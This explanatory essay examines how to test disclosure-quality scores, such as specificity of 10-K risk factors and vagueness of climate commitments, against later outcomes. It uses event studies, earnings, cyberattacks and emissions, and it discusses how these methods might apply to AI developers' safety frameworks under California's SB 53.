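# Testing Disclosure-Quality Scores Against What Companies Later Do

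## What it means to test a disclosure score against outcomes

A disclosure-quality score is a number that researchers assign to a document to rate how informative its text is. Accounting researchers have built such scores for decades, mostly for the annual reports of listed companies, and people who study AI have recently begun scoring developers' safety policies in a similar way. Researchers use the scores to rank companies or to see whether a new rule made companies more forthcoming. Both uses assume that the score reflects how informative the text actually is.

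Nobody can observe disclosure quality directly. Hassan and Marston (2019), in *Corporate Financial Disclosure Measurement in the Empirical Accounting Literature*, reviewed 280 empirical studies published between 2005 and 2016, found eleven kinds of measure in use, and described disclosure as "a theoretical construct which is not directly observable". Researchers therefore can't check a disclosure score the way an engineer checks a thermometer against boiling water. They need a substitute, called the outcome measure, which is usually some later event or behavior that ought to go with better or worse documents. When researchers accept the outcome measure as correct for the purpose of judging the score, they call it the ground truth, although it can be less reliable than that name suggests.

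For some of the measures that Hassan and Marston list, researchers infer disclosure quality from other variables, such as market values, rather than from the text. A market variable can therefore serve as the measure of disclosure in one study and as the outcome in another, but using it as both in the same study would make the test circular.

### Risk factors and safety frameworks

Companies listed in the United States file an annual report on Form 10-K. The SEC, the US securities regulator, says the risk factors section (Item 1A) covers "the most significant risks that apply to the company or to its securities". Annual reports have had to include this section since 2005; before that, only companies preparing to sell shares to the public had to write one. Companies can describe the risks in words alone, which gives them a great deal of freedom in how they write the section. Readers soon complained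 of boilerplate, and the SEC's own staff sometimes agreed. One SEC reviewer told Eagle Materials, a maker of building materials, that its note on how markets might affect its pension assets was "too broad and generic", and that it was not apparent why the risk would be unique to that company. The current rule, reprinted in the National Law Review, discourages companies from listing risks that could apply to any company and requires them to put any they do list at the end of the section.

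A safety framework is a newer kind of document, in which an AI developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Developers began publishing these frameworks voluntarily, but California now requires the largest developers to do so under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) reported that the governor signed the act on September 29, 2025, with an effective date of January 1, 2026.

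*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) applies its main duties to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Each developer must write, publish, and comply with a framework that describes its approach to ten matters, including the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors, and the security of its unreleased models. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.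 Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

An analysis that the California Assembly prepared before enactment noted that the bill set no particular standards for developers' framework disclosures; it required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. A year after the law passed, the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) still listed the right level of detail among the choices facing California. New York and Illinois have meanwhile enacted their own laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A growing number of legal duties therefore depend on documents that developers can largely make as precise or vague as they choose, so it would be useful to have a score for vagueness and to test whether it works.

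### Computing a specificity score

The best-documented example comes from accounting. In *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) divide the number of concrete items in a risk factors section by the number of words in it. The seven types of item are percentages, sums of money, times, dates, and the names of people, places and organizations. A program recognizes and counts these items, which makes it feasible to score thousands of reports.

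Two versions of one sentence illustrate the idea. "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply" has nine words and two concrete items, a place (China) and an organization (Microsoft), so it scores 2/9, or about 0.22. The generic version, "One of our geographic segments relies heavily on one supplier", has ten words and no concrete items, so it scores 0. The published scores leave filler words out of the total, which would raise the first figure somewhat. Whole sections score much lower than the China sentence, with an average of 0.054 across 14,865 annual reports, or roughly five concrete items per hundred words.

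Reports from two companies show what the count measures. Williams Controls, a maker of vehicle components that scored high, reported in 2007 that the Volvo Group had accounted for 17%, 16% and 18% of its sales in the three preceding years. That clause alone contains the name of an organization and three percentages. Tennant Company, which scored low, wrote in 2010 that it bought some components from a single supplier, without naming the supplier or the components. Most readers would agree that Williams Controls had told them more.

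But the same Williams Controls section says that the company's products must comply with the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, which a federal agency administers. The program should find an organization and a date there too. Concrete details like these can still be generic within an industry, since any other maker of truck parts could have printed the same sentence.

Other scores address that problem differently. A score for standardized language measures how much of a document consists of phrases so common among other companies that they give little information about this one. Year-to-year similarity measures how much of a company's text repeats its text from the year before. Neither can replace the specificity score, because a company can repeat the same precise customer list every year or write a new paragraph that contains no specific information.

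### Construct validity and predictive validity

A disclosure score can be valid in two senses. It has construct validity if it measures the quality it is named after. For example, a specificity score should usually rank documents in the same order as careful human readers would when judging specificity. A score has predictive validity if it forecasts later outcomes that it ought to forecast.

Hope and colleagues checked their program's specificity scores against human ratings. They drew 95 risk factors sections of 1,200 to 2,000 words, nineteen from each fifth of the program's ranking, and asked final-year undergraduate and doctoral students in accounting to rate how specific each text was. They received 94 ratings. The students' average rating fell steadily from the program's top fifth to its bottom fifth, and the correlation between the two sets of ratings across individual texts was 0.51.

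They call this "external validity" and describe the correlation of 0.51 as high. It is respectable, but squaring it gives about 0.26, so the program's score accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in the students' ratings. Some of the rest is surely noise in those ratings. With 94 ratings for 95 texts, it seems that one student read each text, in which case we can't tell how closely two students would have agreed. A correlation of 0.51 would look excellent if two careful readers' ratings correlate at only 0.6, and rather poor if they correlate at 0.9.

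Even a perfect correlation would have left much untested, because the students judged only whether a text was specific. They did not judge whether it was true or complete, and they had no information about what the company did next. Hope and colleagues acknowledge that their own argument assumes companies can give or withhold specifics but cannot supply false ones. That simplification may be tolerable for studying how investors respond to audited companies' filings, but it assumes away most of the question of whether a company keeps its word.

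Predictive validity needs evidence from outside the document. Hope and colleagues supply some by comparing their score with share-price movements when the report comes out. In this kind of test, unlike one based on the students' ratings, a score can forecast an outcome for the wrong reason. In their data, companies whose share prices had swung more in the previous year tended to write more specific risk factors, and companies that spent heavily on research, and so had more to hide from competitors, wrote less specific ones. If someone now finds that specific documents precede trouble, the documents may have had nothing to do with it, because volatile businesses get into trouble more often and also tend to write more specifically. This is why studies in this literature control for so many variables, and why researchers need to say before looking at the data which outcome the score should forecast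 and in which direction.

### Warnings and promises

Suppose a company warns that it may lose its largest customer, and a year later the customer is still there. The warning was not false. If the chance of losing the customer was one in twenty, then about nineteen out of twenty companies in the same position would keep theirs, and all twenty would have had good reason to print the warning.

A disclosed risk that later occurs is also weak evidence of good disclosure, because a company that lists every risk its lawyers can think of will have mentioned whichever one occurs. A company comes closest to a clear error when it leaves out a serious risk it knew about and then suffers it, but someone still has to establish what the company knew.

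As Hope and colleagues relay it, Schrand and Elliott wrote in a 1998 summary of a conference on risk and financial reporting that the completeness and accuracy of risk disclosures are hard to evaluate because there is no settling up after the fact. Readers can compare an earnings forecast with the earnings the company later reports, but they have no comparable result for checking a risk disclosure.

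Hope and colleagues argue that specificity helps because it makes the disclosed information easier to verify later. This seems half right. An auditor with access to the accounts of Williams Controls could confirm that Volvo bought 17% of its output, but that wouldn't make it any easier to determine whether the company was right to worry about losing Volvo, or whether it worried enough.

Warnings and promises call for different outcome measures. When a company warns that something may happen, a researcher can ask whether the risk materialized across a large number of companies, or whether investors learned anything from the warning. When a company promises to do something, it controls whether the promise comes true, so the measure is whether it did what it promised.

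Safety frameworks consist mostly of promises, often conditional ones. A typical example comes from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company designates as its framework under SB 53. If a model's remaining risks are higher than the company considers acceptable, OpenAI will not release it until further safeguards "sufficiently minimize risk". A score based on counting names, dates and amounts would be 0 for the framework's wording of this rule, the same as for the sentence about the unnamed supplier. Yet the rule commits the company to hold a model back in certain circumstances. It is vague because "acceptable" and "sufficiently" leave open when those circumstances have arisen. A vagueness score, as the term is used here, rates how far a commitment leaves open what the company must do and when. This is a different property from the density of concrete items, so evidence that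 validates a specificity score for risk factors does not automatically validate a vagueness score.

Some promises apply only if a model reaches a certain tier of dangerous capability. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a new tier by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". If a developer never finds that a model has reached the tier, the promise never applies, and the developer's record shows no broken promise even though the promise was never tested. Anyone using kept and broken promises as an outcome therefore has to know first which promises applied, and the main source for that is the company's own determination.

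Some sentences in a framework are not worded as promises. OpenAI describes in the present tense how it encrypts and monitors its unreleased models, and it labels most of its tiers for loss of control over a model as exploratory. SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its framework and does not distinguish between types of sentence, so a description of current practice probably binds the developer about as much as a promise does, while a tier labeled exploratory may bind it to very little. Anyone who scores these documents has to decide how to treat each kind. They also have to record dates, because a developer may revise its framework, and its conduct should be compared with the version in force at the time.

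### Base rates, false positives and AUC

Once the deadlines for companies' promises have passed and someone has recorded which companies broke them, the remaining step is to compare the scores with that record. A small invented example shows most of what can go wrong.

Ten companies publish frameworks. A rater gives each a different vagueness score, from 1 for the most precise to 10 for the vaguest. Two of the ten, those that scored 9 and 6, later break a commitment. The base rate, the share of companies for which the outcome occurs, is 20%.

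If the rater flags every company that scored 8 or more, they catch the violator at 9, miss the violator at 6, and wrongly flag the companies at 8 and 10, which are false positives. That makes three mistakes in ten. Someone who read none of the documents and predicted no violation for all ten companies would have made only two. When violations are rare, the share of correct predictions is a poor way to judge a score, because predicting "no violation" every time is hard to beat.

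A common alternative is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen violator scores higher than a randomly chosen non-violator. It requires no cut-off for raising an alarm. Two violators and eight non-violators make sixteen pairs. The violator with a score of 9 outscores seven of the eight non-violators, all but the company with a 10, and the violator with a score of 6 outscores five. The violator therefore scores higher in twelve of the sixteen pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.75. The AUC would be about 0.5 for a score unrelated to violations and 1 for a perfect score. An AUC well below 0.5 would mean that vaguer companies tended to have fewer violations.

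The AUC does not depend on the base rate, which makes it useful for comparing studies but easy to misread. If only 20 of 1,000 companies are violators, and the alarm still flags half of the violators and a quarter of the rest, it flags 10 violators and 245 non-violators. The AUC is still 0.75, but the share of flags that are correct has fallen from one in three to about one in twenty-five.

All of this assumes that the record of violations is complete, which it rarely is. The detection rate is the share of actual violations that become publicly known. Suppose that only one of the two violations among the ten companies becomes known, so the other violator appears in the data as innocent. If the known violator is the company that scored 9, it outscores eight of the nine others, and the AUC rises to 0.89. If it is the company that scored 6, it outscores five of the nine, and the AUC drops to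 0.56, barely better than chance. The companies' documents and conduct are the same in both cases. The second case may well be more likely, because the company that scored 6 made the more precise promise, and outsiders can more easily tell when a company has broken a precise promise.

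## Stock-market reactions as the test

Every listed company has a share price on every trading day, whether or not anyone catches it in a violation. If an annual report changes investors' view of the company, the price should move when the report comes out. Accounting researchers use that movement to test disclosure scores. If investors learn more from specific text than from vague text, prices should move more when companies file specific reports.

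### How an event study works

Researchers call this method an event study. They first estimate the expected return, the percentage by which the share price would probably have changed on a given day without the event. The simplest estimate uses the overall market's return. If a company's shares have usually moved 1.2% for every 1% move in the market, and the market rises 0.5% that day, the expected return is 0.6%. Hope and colleagues use a fuller version, the Fama-French three-factor model. It also accounts for the fact that small companies' shares tend to move together, as do shares with low prices relative to the companies' accounting value.

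The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected return. Researchers usually add up the abnormal returns for the day before the filing, the filing day and the day after, since news can leak early or take a day to sink in. Here is an invented company with the sensitivity of 1.2:

| Day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day before filing | +0.5% | +0.6% | +0.4% | −0.2% |
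| Filing day | −1.0% | −1.2% | −3.1% | −1.9% |
| Day after filing | +1.0% | +1.2% | +1.3% | +0.1% |
| Three-day sum | | +0.6% | −1.4% | −2.0% |

The shares fell by 1.4% when they should have risen by 0.6%, so the three-day abnormal return is −2.0%. Suppose a second company's report reassures investors and produces an abnormal return of +2.0%. The average for the two companies is zero, which would suggest that investors learned nothing from either report. The average of the absolute values, which ignore the minus sign, is 2.0%.

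Researchers who can predict which way a share price will move keep the sign of the movement. Hope and his co-authors could not predict the direction, so they used the absolute value. A specific risk factor may reveal that a danger is larger or smaller than investors had assumed, and investors may also pay a little more for a share because they are less unsure how risky it is.

A drawback of using absolute returns is that volatile shares move a lot in any three days. If a company's daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation (a common measure of spread) of 2%, its absolute three-day return will average about 2.8% with no news at all. With half that standard deviation, the average will be 1.4%. Companies with volatile shares also tend to write more specific risk factors, so a careless study could attribute to the text price movements that would have happened in any week.

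### Specific risk factors and share prices

Hope and colleagues calculated the absolute three-day return for 14,865 annual reports that companies filed from 2006 to 2011. It averaged 4%, compared with 6% around the same companies' earnings announcements. They estimated how this return varied with the specificity score while holding about twenty other variables constant. These included the company's size and past volatility, the length and readability of the report, the number of risk words in the risk factors section, and the market's reaction to the latest earnings.

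Prices moved more when the risk factors were more specific. A score one standard deviation higher, or about three more concrete items per hundred words, went with an extra 0.08 percentage points of movement, about a fiftieth of the average reaction. The effect is statistically significant at the 5% level, meaning that an estimate this far from zero would occur less than 5% of the time if specificity had no relationship with price movements. But detecting it took a very large sample, and the length of the annual report had a larger effect.

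Trading volume gave a similar but weaker result. Prices reflect what investors believe on average, but people trade partly because they disagree, so a report can set off trading without moving the price. Hope and his co-authors compared daily trading volume in the three days with daily volume over a period of fifty trading days that ended about two weeks before the filing. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 2% more abnormal volume, significant only at the 10% level.

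They also split the score into its parts. Amounts of money, percentages, dates and times were clearly related to price movements. The estimate for names of people, places and organizations was in the expected direction, but the relationship was not clear. This result gives less support to the example of the China business that relies on Microsoft, because that sentence differs from its generic version only in its names.

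The most serious rival explanation is that the score identifies companies whose share prices react strongly to everything. The researchers ran a placebo test, checking whether each company's score from its 2006 report "predicted" price movements around its reports for 2001 to 2004, when companies did not yet have to include risk factors. If the score merely reflected some fixed feature of the company, it should have predicted those movements too, but it had no significant effect.

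That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the placebo test used only 4,158 reports and its estimate is imprecise. The estimate works out at roughly 3 basis points per standard deviation, with a 95% confidence interval from about −8 to +15, so the true placebo effect could be zero or as large as the effect in the main test. Hope and his co-authors also mention, without printing the figures, that when a company's score rose from one year to the next, the market's reaction tended to rise too. This second check is more convincing because a fixed feature of the company could not produce that pattern.

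### Analysts' bull and bear valuations

The same researchers tried a test with a one-year horizon. Since 2007 the investment bank Morgan Stanley has required its analysts to publish three valuations for each share: a base case, an optimistic "bull" case and a pessimistic "bear" case. If an analyst values a share at $100 in the base case, $130 in the bull case and $70 in the bear case, the spread is $60, or 60% of the base case. An analyst who understands which companies are risky should give wide spreads to companies whose share prices later end up far from the base case.

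Hope and colleagues collected 627 such sets of valuations by hand, 260 for companies in the top fifth for specificity and 367 for companies in the bottom fifth. In the top group, a spread ten percentage points wider was associated with a miss about 1.6 points larger a year later. In the bottom group, the miss was about 0.5 points larger, which could easily be chance. Analysts seem to have judged better how uncertain a company was when the company had written specifically.

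The paper also claims that specific companies had significantly smaller misses, but its table does not support this. The estimate has a t-statistic of −1.4, short of the usual threshold of about −2, and it applies to a company whose bull and bear valuations are identical. At the average spread of 63%, the same estimates imply slightly larger misses for the specific companies. The narrower finding about spreads still stands, though it comes from one bank's analysts in a period that includes the financial crisis. This kind of evidence is useful because it tests whether readers could use a document to anticipate something, which three days of price movement can't show.

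### Studies that count risk text

Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings*, counted the risk-related words in each company's risk factors section and compared the count with an estimate of how many the company would be expected to use. When a company used more than expected, its shares were more volatile afterwards and moved more strongly with the market. Its share price also tended to fall around the filing date, as one would expect if investors had learned of new dangers. The researchers could use the direction of the price change as well as its size, because the risk factors section is meant to contain only bad news.

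Companies that faced more of a given type of risk, such as tax or legal risk, gave it a larger share of the risk section. The researchers had reason to doubt that they would find anything, because some warnings are generic. Remington Arms, a gun maker, warned in its 2009 report that "weather and other Acts of God" might destroy its inventory. Hope and colleagues later combined the two approaches and found that the fall in share price that accompanies more risk words is larger when the section is specific, although the result is barely statistically significant.

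According to Hope and his co-authors, Kravet and Muslu (2013) found that when a company's annual report had more sentences containing words about uncertainty than the previous year's, trading volume was unusually high around the filing and the shares were more volatile afterwards.

Higher volatility is an odd sign of a good document. It can show that companies with more to warn about write more warnings, but not that they write them well, since a company could raise its count by adding ten vague paragraphs. Investors' uncertainty about how risky a company is can also fall while the risk itself looks greater. *Changes in Risk Factor Disclosures and the Variance Risk Premium* uses option prices to estimate that uncertainty, and finds less of it when companies have changed more of the individual risk factors they disclose. This measure of changes adds information beyond simple word counts.

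### Changes that investors missed

The three-day test assumes that investors read the document within three days. Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2018), in *Lazy Prices*, give strong reasons to doubt this. They compared the text of US companies' annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014 with the same companies' earlier reports. An investor who bought shares in the companies that changed their text least and bet against those that changed it most would have earned 34 to 58 basis points a month over the following year, after allowing for standard risk factors. When they used only changes in the risk factors section, the return was 188 basis points a month, or over 22% a year.

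Stock prices did not measurably react on the days companies filed the reports. The gains came months later, when the underlying news came out. Companies that had changed their text later reported lower earnings, disappointed analysts and more often went bankrupt.

Baxter International, a maker of medical products, shows how this can happen. In its report for 2008, Baxter warned that it might face additional charges over its Colleague infusion pumps. In its report for 2009, filed on February 23, 2010, it warned of "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments" and used the word "recall" 50% more often. The share price did not react. In late April, *The New York Times* reported that regulators were tightening the rules for such pumps, and in early May it reported that Baxter was recalling the Colleague. The shares fell by more than 20% in about two weeks.

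Earlier researchers, including Brown and Tucker (2011), had noticed that stock-market reactions to changed text were fading and concluded that the documents had become less informative. Cohen and colleagues also find no reaction, but they think investors stopped noticing the changes. The average annual report had grown to about six times its 1995 length. Cohen and colleagues cite a count by Loughran and McDonald in which people downloaded the average company's report from the SEC's website only about 28 times right after filing, although some investors would have read it elsewhere.

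The three-day test is more informative when prices move than when they don't. If prices move more for specific reports, investors have probably learned something, but a lack of movement could mean either that the text contained nothing new or that nobody compared it with last year's. A score that flagged Baxter's new wording would have failed the test, even though events two months later proved the score right.

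A researcher could measure returns over a longer period, but the estimate of the expected return then matters far more. A small error in it makes almost no difference over three days, but an error of half a percentage point a month adds up to 6% over twelve months, nearly as much as the 7% a year at the top of the range for whole reports. Plenty of unrelated news will also have arrived by then.

The SEC wants companies to update their risk factors instead of copying them from the previous year, so by its standard the companies that changed their text disclosed better. But those companies also did worse afterwards, and Cohen and his co-authors classify 86% of the changes as negative in tone. Anyone who assumed that good disclosure should precede good results would have concluded from these data that copying last year's text is a sign of good disclosure.

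### Effects that fade

A return of 22% a year from comparing documents is large enough to raise doubts. The *Internet Appendix for "Lazy Prices"* repeats the risk factors test for 2003 to 2014, but the original sample already included those years. Filings from after 2014 would make a fairer test, and the record of other published return predictors suggests that the effect would shrink. *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (2022) puts the average decline after the original sample period at 42%, which would reduce 188 basis points a month to about 109. *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022) reports a gradual decline of about 25% after three years and 50% after ten. Across the 72 predictors in *Why and how systematic strategies decay* (2021), more recent discoveries fared worse, with the loss in return per unit of risk growing by five percentage points for each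 later year of publication.

Part of such a decline may reflect luck in the original result, since journals prefer striking findings. *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* limits that part to the decline in the first three years, about half of the total, and attributes the rest to real changes in returns. The two causes have very different implications for validating a disclosure score. If traders learn to compare this year's text with last year's, prices will move on the filing date and the later returns will disappear, but the text will be as informative as before. Because market outcomes always depend on the readers as well as the document, earnings and bankruptcies, which depend much less on who read the report, seem the better evidence in *Lazy Prices*, even though the returns get most of the attention.

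Sometimes the documents do get worse. Beatty, Cheng and Zhang (2019), in *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?*, found that stock, option and bond markets reacted to unexpected risk factor disclosures in 2006–2008 and much less in 2009–2014. The change came from newly written disclosures, not repeated ones, though investor inattention could still explain some of it. The disclosures also became less closely linked to companies' later bankruptcy risk. Inattention is unlikely to explain that result, because Beatty and colleagues measured bankruptcy risk with the Altman Z-score, a formula that relies mostly on accounting ratios. They interpret the findings as a sign that the text had come to reflect companies' real risks less closely.

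This means the 8-basis-point result, an average over all six years, may overstate what investors were getting from specific text by 2011, because slightly more than half of the reports in that sample date from 2006–2008. Companies in the same sample also padded their risk factors. The average section grew from 4,193 words in 2006 to 6,051 in 2011, while the share of concrete items fell from 5.57% to 5.22%.

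### Voluntary and mandatory warnings

The legal setting can also change what a score measures. A 1995 federal law gave companies some protection from lawsuits over their forecasts if the forecasts came with "meaningful cautionary statements". For the next ten years, companies had little reason to write risk factors unless they feared such lawsuits. The SEC then required nearly all companies to write them.

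Nelson and Pritchard (2014), in *Carrot or Stick?*, followed 181 companies with a high risk of being sued and 112 with a low risk from 1996 to 2010. While risk disclosure was voluntary, high-risk companies that wrote more about their risks had more volatile shares in the following year, and their shares moved more strongly with the market. Low-risk companies that wrote more had less volatile shares. After the SEC made risk disclosure mandatory, the difference between the two groups was no longer significant.

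Their abstract describes high-risk companies' risk factors as "significantly more informative" than low-risk companies' when disclosure was voluntary "but not when disclosure is mandated". The gap between the groups disappeared under the mandate, but risk factors still carried information in both. Companies that wrote more still had more volatile shares afterwards, although writing more was no longer linked to market-wide movements. The rule seems to have brought the low-risk companies' text up to a similar standard, at least on this measure.

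Nelson and Pritchard also tested year-to-year similarity and readability, which are closer to measures of quality than a word count is. Neither predicted how risky the shares would be. Their sample of fewer than 300 companies may have been too small to detect a modest relationship, and *Lazy Prices* found a strong one between similarity and later returns in a much larger sample. Still, Nelson and Pritchard's result is a reason not to assume that a boilerplate score works just because a word count does.

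A researcher who had validated a word count of risk factors sections in 2003 would have had to validate it again in 2006, after the SEC began requiring the section in annual reports. A long section had partly reflected a company's fear of lawsuits, but under the rule it also partly reflected compliance. California's SB 53 brought a similar change to safety frameworks when it took effect in January 2026, so evidence about scores from the voluntary period may not hold for the frameworks developers write now.

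### Why the test transfers poorly to safety frameworks

A price reaction is evidence that investors learned something they considered relevant to the company's value, but not that it was true. A company that made up a large customer and disclosed the customer's name and share of sales would get a high specificity score and probably a strong price reaction. The price would fall back when the lie came out, long after the three-day window. Investors also don't have to approve of a company's conduct to trade on what it discloses.

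This limitation is tolerable for annual reports because they exist largely for investors. Safety frameworks concern harm that would fall mostly on other people. If a developer replaced a vague promise to hold back dangerous models with a precise one, investors might mark the shares down because a profitable product was now more likely to be late, mark them up because a disaster would be expensive, or ignore the change. Any of these reactions would be compatible with a real improvement in the text, so none could validate a vagueness score. The law also gives shareholders little reason to care, because the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer that SB 53's main duties cover.

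The test also faces practical obstacles. A developer without listed shares has no share price to study, and one that listed recently has little price history from which to estimate expected returns. At a conglomerate such as Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, advertising news also moves the share price, so a reaction to a safety framework is hard to isolate. If a developer publishes a framework on the same day as a new model, nobody can tell which of the two moved the price. The results from accounting are not encouraging for this industry either, because Hope and colleagues found the link between specificity and price movements only among companies with no recorded research spending, and AI developers spend enormous sums on research.

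Even without these problems, there are far too few documents. With 50 frameworks instead of 14,865 annual reports, and everything else equal, the margin of error would be about seventeen times as wide. An effect would have to reach about 115 basis points per standard deviation to be distinguishable from chance, which is about fourteen times the effect in the accounting data.

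## Whether disclosed risks came true and promises were kept

Share prices reflect how investors interpret a document, but researchers can also look at what later happened to the company itself. If warnings are informative, companies that issue new ones should run into trouble more often than companies that don't.

### New warnings and later losses

In its quarterly report, Form 10-Q, a company has to update its risk factors only if they have changed since its last annual report, so the 10-Q is a better place to look for new warnings. Filzen (2011), in *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports*, compared companies that updated their risk factors during the year with companies that did not. About a quarter of the 7,212 quarterly reports in the sample, which covered 2006 to 2009, contained an update. In a 2009 update, Capella Education disclosed that the tax authorities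 were auditing its payroll taxes. The company would owe tax on a large part of its workforce if they decided that its adjunct teachers were employees and not contractors.

In the quarter after an update, the earnings of companies with updates fell short of analysts' forecasts by about 1.8 cents per share more than other companies' earnings did. Filzen used forecasts made before the quarterly report came out, so the forecasts could not reflect the new warning. Investors also noticed the updates. Over the three days starting with the filing, companies with updates had abnormal returns 0.43 percentage points lower than other companies, a difference of about $5.3 million for a company of average size.

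The results for the whole financial year look stronger. Companies that published an update had roughly twice the odds of landing in the worst tenth for unexpected earnings, and the difference was gone by the following year. But Filzen measured the year's earnings against expectations from the start of that year, so the total includes quarters that ended before the company wrote the update. A company that had a terrible spring and wrote about it in the summer would count as a successful prediction. The next-quarter test avoids this problem, but in that test the odds of a very bad result were only about 20% higher, which is significant only at the 10% level. The next-quarter results also mostly lose significance when Filzen divides the forecast errors by the share price, as many researchers do. Quarterly warnings probably contain some information about the near future, but the part that clearly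 came before the bad news is small.

Filzen also counted how often each update used 37 business words such as "lawsuit", "demand" and "revenue". The presence of an update predicted the next quarter's earnings but this count did not, which is discouraging for anyone who builds text scores.

Companies can also withdraw warnings, but they rarely do so in quarterly reports. Only two of the 200 that Filzen read had deleted a risk factor. Gaulin (2019), in *Risk Fact or Fiction*, followed individual risk factors instead of whole sections, which showed when companies dropped warnings as well as when they added them. Managers tended to time both to match when they could expect trouble. The removals seem to be more persuasive evidence than the additions, because a company that is only protecting itself against lawsuits has a reason to add warnings but little reason to delete any. Gaulin also found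 that companies changed their risk factors after legal action, in a way consistent with using warnings to protect against lawsuits. This effect lasted for several years, so some new warnings reflect a recent lawsuit more than a new danger.

Researchers can also mistake a reaction to an event for a prediction of it. Smelcer, Tucker and Xia (2023) examined how investment funds wrote about inflation, public health crises and severe weather, and found that the funds adjusted their disclosures in response to outside events, as honest funds should. But if a fund adds a pandemic warning a month after a pandemic begins, and a researcher compares that year's report with that year's losses, the fund will seem to have foreseen the pandemic. To avoid this, researchers need the dates of both the text and the event, not just the years.

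### Cybersecurity warnings and later attacks

A company can miss its earnings forecast for reasons unrelated to the risks it described. Cyberattacks can be matched more closely to companies' warnings. Florackis, Louca and colleagues (2020), in *Cybersecurity Risk*, collected the passages about hacking in the risk factors sections of US-listed companies for 2007 to 2018. They identified companies that had suffered a major attack, then scored every company by how closely its passage resembled what the attacked companies had written in the previous year.

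Companies that scored one standard deviation higher were 92.7% more likely to be attacked later. If the chance had been 1 in 100, it would rise to nearly 2 in 100, so most companies with high scores would still not be attacked. High scorers tended to write that hackers were becoming more sophisticated and were hard to stop even with good defenses, while low scorers tended to write that their precautions were adequate. The high scorers' passages were also longer and more precise.

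This is good evidence that risk factors contain real information, but weaker evidence that any score measures the quality of disclosure. Florackis and colleagues used past attacks to determine which wording counted, rather than deciding in advance what a good passage looks like, and the resulting score measures how exposed a company is. A company at low risk of attack can write an excellent short passage and get a low score. Companies that seemed to disclose better, with longer and more precise passages, were also more likely to get into trouble, as were the companies that changed their text in *Lazy Prices*.

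The record of attacks has gaps as well. Florackis and colleagues took it from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a nonprofit, and used a news database to pick out the attacks with wide coverage. Attacks on large, well-known companies are more likely to end up in such a record. Since the score is also related to company size, some of the match between scores and recorded attacks may come from publicity.

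*Cyber Risk* (Jamilov, Rey and Tahoun, 2023) found a similar result using a different kind of text, companies' quarterly earnings calls with analysts. The newest abstract of this work, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anatomy of Cyber Risk* (2026), covers more than 14,000 companies in over 90 countries. The researchers checked their measure against human readers and a language model (construct validity) and found that it predicted actual attacks (predictive validity).

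### Value at risk, a warning with a number

None of these warnings includes a probability, but banks publish one that does. Value at risk is the loss a bank expects to exceed only rarely. A bank might report a one-day value at risk of $10 million at the 99% level, meaning that it expects to lose more than $10 million on its trading positions on one trading day in a hundred. Anyone with the bank's daily trading results can count the days when it lost more than that. There should be two or three in a year of 250 trading days.

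If the bank's figure is accurate, and one day's result is unrelated to the next, the probabilities for a year are as follows:

| Days on which the loss exceeded the limit | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8% |
| 1 to 4 | 81% |
| 5 to 9 | 11% |
| 10 or more | 0.03% |

Five bad days are therefore a reason for suspicion, and ten are close to proof. The check can also miss a real problem. A bank that exceeds its limit on 2% of days on average, twice the rate it claims, will still have fewer than five bad days in about 44% of years. Trading losses tend to cluster in a crisis, so researchers count the bad days and also check whether they come in a row.

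A bank that reports far too high a limit can't go unnoticed for long, because it will never exceed that limit, whereas a bank with an accurate limit has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting through 1,000 trading days without exceeding it. Companies that pad their risk factors don't face a similar check, because their warnings have no stated probabilities and so nobody can show that too few came true.

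The bank states an amount, a probability and a date, so its forecast can be tested every trading day. A typical risk factor gives none of these, which is why Filzen and others had to pool thousands of reports to learn anything.

### Vague climate commitments and later emissions

Promises are a closer precedent for safety frameworks than warnings are, and climate promises can be checked against greenhouse gas emissions, which are measured in tons. In *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions* (2024), Bingler, Kraus and colleagues trained a language model to find climate commitments in companies' annual reports and decide whether each was specific. Their "cheap talk index" is the share of those commitments that are non-specific, so a report with six non-specific commitments out of ten scores 0.6. The index is closer to a vagueness score than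 any measure in the research on risk factors, because it rates only the commitments in a report.

Bingler and colleagues computed the index for 14,584 annual reports by large companies around the world, covering 2010 to 2020, and compared it with the growth of each company's emissions. According to the published abstract, cheap talk is associated with higher emissions growth, but their slides show that this depends on the period. There was no significant relationship across all eleven years. From 2017 to 2020, however, companies with a larger share of vague commitments increased their total emissions faster (p < 0.001).

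The relationship was clear for total emissions, which include those of suppliers and customers. It was weaker for emissions from a company's own operations and the energy it buys, which the company controls most directly, and was significant in only one of the two versions for 2017 to 2020. Even for total emissions, the whole statistical model, with its controls for country, sector and year, explained only about 7% of the variation in emissions growth. The index may be useful for comparing large groups of companies, but it predicts very little about what a particular company will do.

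Bingler and colleagues also compared the index with negative news about companies' environmental conduct. Companies with more cheap talk had more bad news in the following year, but companies with more bad news also wrote more cheap talk, perhaps to repair their reputations. Because bad news can cause vague promises, it is a doubtful measure of their outcomes.

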